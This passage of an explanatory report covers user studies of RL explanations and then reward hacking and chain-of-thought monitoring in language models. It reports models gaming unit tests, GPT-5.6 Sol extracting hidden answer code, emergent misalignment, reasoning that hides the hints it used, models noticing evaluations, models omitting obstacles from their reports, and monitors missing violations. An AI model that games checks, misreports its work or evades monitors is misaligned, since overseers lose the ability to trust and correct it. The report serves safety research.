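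Participants' reports do suggest that the explanation directed their attention. After reading it, most said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas after watching a rollout they often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn, even though the researchers had reminded them of all four goals. A designer who works by trial and error is in much the same position as someone watching a rollout.

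The explanation did not make the work feel significantly easier. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. Some liked the rollout because it gave them a specific movement to correct. The explanation always named the right feature in this study, but the method would sometimes name the wrong one, and people might then concentrate on something the robot had already learned.

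### Evidence about reward design and evidence about trust

Of these studies, only the robot arm study measured whether people improved a reward. The fault that eight people noticed using reward bars also matters to designers, because it was in what the agent expected and wasn't visible in its choices. The preference for text summaries and the ratings of trust in the StarCraft agent show only how people feel about an agent or an explanation, not whether the reward is right.

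Better predictions are indirect evidence that explanations help designers, who may notice a bad policy before anyone uses it if they can predict what the agent will do. But participants mostly made predictions in situations like those they had already seen, within an hour or two of first seeing the agent. In half of the StarCraft clips, they had to combine what they had learned from several earlier explanations, and they did slightly worse on these. No participants had to predict what an agent would do after a change like moving the coin in CoinRun, where watching ordinary play leads to the wrong prediction and an explanation would be most useful.

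Most participants were also students or people hired online, with no training in reinforcement learning. A reward designer can read code and training logs, and might benefit more from reward bars than a beginner or need them less. The Lunar Lander tuning study did recruit practitioners, but it gave participants a score for their reward rather than an explanation of the agent. Researchers could test whether explanations help designers by planting known faults in several reward functions. They could give some designers only videos of the trained agents and others an explanation as well, then count how many faults each group finds and repairs.

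## Language models trained by reinforcement: graders and written reasoning

Many large language models write out their reasoning, in text anyone can read, before they answer or act. This chain of thought comes from the policy itself, whereas most of the explanations in the reader studies came from a separate program that described the agent from outside. The model's weights are far harder to interpret than those of a maze or Sokoban network, because there are vastly more of them. Its reward is also harder to write, because a good piece of software has no simple score like the number of steps on which an agent is fed.

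### How a grader trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common way to train a reasoning model. Developers first train it to imitate long examples of written reasoning, then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

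The reward comes from a grader, which may take several forms:

- An answer check compares the model's final answer with a stored solution.
- Unit tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.
- A rubric lists what a good response should contain, and a person or another model scores the response against it.
- A learned judge gives scores based on people's earlier choices, as in preference learning.

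Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes language-model graders that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward.

If the grader gives a single score at the end, a simple form of the update is

θ ← θ + α × A × (∇ log π(x₁) + ∇ log π(x₂) + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, each with its probability given the text before it, and A is the amount by which the score exceeded the average for that task. The same A multiplies every term. If a response contains 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a correct answer of five tokens, this update pushes up the probability of all 2,005, whether or not the reasoning produced the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about faithfulness: training evaluates the answer, and a model can reach the answer without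 following the route it writes down.

### A coding task that one line can pass

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has to write a function called "verify". The function receives a quadratic equation and two proposed roots, and should return "ok" only if both are correct. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the roots are 2 and 3, which a proper function would confirm by substitution:

4 − 10 + 6 = 0

9 − 15 + 6 = 0

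The developer writes one unit test. It calls the function with this equation and these roots, and gives a reward of 1 if the result is "ok" and 0 otherwise.

A function that always returns "ok" also earns 1, even though it would accept 4 as a root when 16 − 20 + 6 = 2, not 0. The test checks only one output for one input, so it also doesn't measure whether the code is secure, fast or easy for others to maintain.

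Models do write about such gaps. *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes a chain of thought from a task about polynomials. It includes the line "tests only call verify and assert ok", followed by a question about whether the model had to implement the rest of the analysis completely.

To see what training does with the invented test, suppose the model makes eight attempts. Six try to write the real function, and two of those work. The other two always return "ok". Four attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.5, and each attempt has an advantage of 0.5 if it passed and −0.5 if it failed. The average advantage for each approach is

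real function: (2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5) / 6 = −0.17

always "ok": 0.5

Training therefore favours the shortcut and, on average, discourages honest attempts. If all six honest attempts had worked, every attempt would have earned a reward of 1, every advantage would have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the test. A weak test does the most harm on tasks that the model can't yet do reliably.

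A second test with a wrong root would catch the shortcut, but a function that stored the answers to both tests would still pass. The developer could then hide the tests and generate new inputs each time. Like the designers of Hungry Thirsty rewards, the developer has to notice each omission before repairing it, and has to do this for thousands of graders if the model is trained on thousands of tasks.

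### When reward hacking affects other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit weak tests may write bad code. It may also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic described this effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 paper on the kind of training that developers use for their products.

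*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the effect separately. In its training runs, misalignment rose clearly around the time models began to hack their rewards, while there was no such rise in runs where models never learned to hack. This is a correlation, and the runs with hacking might have differed in other ways.

A second comparison makes a causal link more plausible. Some models were trained with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. They still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were lower than those of other models that hacked and very similar to those of models that had never hacked. What a model learns from hacking therefore seems to depend partly on whether the prompt allows it. However, inoculation prompting doesn't fix the grader, and users still get code that doesn't do what they asked for.

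*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to produce the same protection by training a model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief under direct questioning, defended it in debate, and described its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. But the training did not protect it against emergent misalignment. A developer who had only asked the model about its beliefs would have expected the protection to work.

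A remedy may also work only under the conditions of the test, just as the CoinRun agent looked well trained until the coin was moved. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when certain features are present in the context.

### One model with three scores

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encountered reward hacking when it tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

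METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
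|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three rows. METR considers none of the estimates robust. Scoring every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several longer tasks. The highest estimate is far beyond the range the tasks can measure. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three rules.

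METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It judged from other benchmark results that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work.

These were evaluation tasks, so the scores were not used to train the model. But a grader that accepted the same attempts during training would have rewarded the cheating. METR's investigators looked for cheating in one fixed set of tasks, which is much easier than checking every response in a large training run.

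### An audit of published coding tests

Even experts make many mistakes when they write tests for others to use. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. A model has to make a requested change so that new tests pass and existing functions still work. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew an earlier recommendation to use it.

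An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, then a researcher made the final judgement. In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each task. The first review labelled 200 tasks as broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) and the second labelled 249 (34.1 per cent).

Some tests were too strict and demanded details that were not in the prompt. Some prompts left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete change could pass, like the function that always returns "ok". The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, but the agents in only 4.1 per cent. This fault may be harder to spot because nothing appears to go wrong when the test runs.

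The published pass rates suggest that models also passed many broken tasks. The best rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the engineers' count is right, only 65.9 per cent of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4 per cent of the total. Tests with too little coverage can account for at most 9.4 points of this. For the rest, the model must have met requirements that were missing or misleading, by luck, by a good guess or because it had seen the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, and that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for this reason.

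An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another LessWrong discussion, found that a model couldn't fairly be expected to solve 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen. The audit's estimate is lower than OpenAI's, but it doesn't count tasks whose tests are too easy.

SWE-bench Pro measures finished models, so the audit doesn't show how many training graders are broken. Training tasks may be better if developers check them carefully, or worse if developers need far more of them. The audit does show how much work checking takes. Five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews, after a program had already narrowed the list. The two main kinds of error were tests that are too strict, which in training would withhold reward from correct work, and tests that are too weak, which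 would reward incomplete work.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A person could read a model's chain of thought to check whether the model solved a task or exploited a gap in the tests, but only if the text faithfully reflects how the model produced its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. This reduced accuracy by up to 36 per cent, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the order and instead justified whichever option they chose.

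Later tests use hints. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how. Researchers find a question that the model gets wrong, add a remark such as "I think the answer is C, but I'm not sure", where C is correct, and ask again. They keep the case if the model now answers C and its reasoning doesn't refer to the hint. The reasoning then omits something that probably changed the answer, although a model that chooses its tokens partly at random can also change its answer by chance.

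In April 2025, Anthropic measured how often two models mentioned the hints they used. The averages were 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. This experiment showed both difficulties covered in this report, since a bad reward produced the wrong behaviour and the written reasoning concealed it.

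A model that leaves out a hint has not necessarily invented the reasons it gives. Exame describes a paper from July 2026 in which Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, if a hint leads a model to try option C first and the model then finds a sound argument for C, the text may accurately report the argument that settled the answer, even though it omits the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The 25 and 39 per cent figures are therefore too low as estimates of how often reasoning is faithful in general, but they are still good evidence that it can omit an important influence.

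Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down intermediate results and use them. On easier questions the text may be what the paper calls "performative", because the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing out reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that models sometimes reach the right answer after making errors in their written steps, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

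The network's activations can contain evidence that the model's written reasoning lacks. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint, and were about as accurate as a language model that read its full reasoning. Probes applied after the model had finished reasoning were more accurate than that reader. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

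### Reasoning as evidence of misbehaviour

Detecting cheating doesn't require a full and faithful explanation of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes that it intends to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. That statement can be useful to the monitor even if much of the model's other reasoning is wrong.

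In the 2025 results, models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to make them much harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could also match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. This takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Replacing a network with a small decision tree involves a similar tradeoff, except that the designer may give up some of the policy's return instead of using more computation.

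Evidence from newer models has weakened that picture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease "substantial". In November, Pachocki and colleagues examined how architecture and several stages of training affect monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They concluded that OpenAI's models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, based on two indirect measures that they describe as imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reached a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so the evidence no longer comes only from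 developers.

More text doesn't always help a monitor find violations, either. Exame describes a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra examined records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of them when it had only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when it also had the full reasoning. A plausible account may have made some violations look acceptable, much as the students who read explanations of rescue workers failed to mark the false ones. But OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, and the two models come from the same family, so they may overlook the same problems. In other experiments, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, the reasoning sometimes exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only actions. Developers would need to test a monitor with and without the reasoning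 before relying on either setup.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning during training can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises developers not to show a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders. It also recommends that people and AI agents check the training tasks, and that developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

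Under this policy, the grader scores only the result, and a monitor or a person reads the reasoning to check whether the result deserves its score. METR counts OpenAI's choice not to train against the chain of thought among the practices that helped reveal GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour.

The separation is easy to break by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had read the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it.

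Another proposal is to train the reasoning deliberately, but for a different quality. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

I = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a model's responses are unsafe. Before reading anything, a person has one bit of uncertainty about whether a response is safe. If the reasoning lets that person predict the answer correctly nine times in ten, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53. If the reasoning leaves the person guessing, it has supplied nothing.

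The method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning. Bakker and Anwar argue that it therefore avoids the usual danger of training against a monitor. For the experiment, the team made three models harder to monitor, and the method improved monitorability in all three. In models that had not been altered this way, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. These were test models, and informative reasoning can still give the wrong reasons.

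### Developers' reports as evidence

Most of the evidence about the most capable models comes from the companies that make them. A developer has the graders, the transcripts and the unreleased versions of the model, so it can show how production training goes wrong, which small experiments with mazes or four-number rewards can't. But the developer also chooses what to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the work. Someone outside OpenAI audited the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but outsiders can't audit training tasks that a company keeps private.

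Some reports deserve more confidence because they reflect badly on the developer. OpenAI, for example, had little commercial reason to announce that its new flagship was harder to monitor. Claims of improvement need more caution, particularly when they rest on a lack of visible misbehaviour. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were obvious and that OpenAI had reported them, but said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection instead of removing the faults.

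Developers' tests may also fail to predict how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that no one can put a model in every possible situation, so its tests are only proxies. According to Exame, an OpenAI study from November 2026 found that six models wrote that they might be taking part in an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Even so, *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not predict the rates accurately.

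A model's account of its own work has similar limits. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

Outside scrutiny has grown, but developers can limit it. In April 2026, OpenAI released data and code for most of its monitorability tests, though some rely on private or restricted data. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information.

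In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may receive model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code and training data. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

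Outsiders can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether training gave it an incentive to work against its developers. Apollo plans a report on this question. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any removals affect their ability to assess its conclusions.
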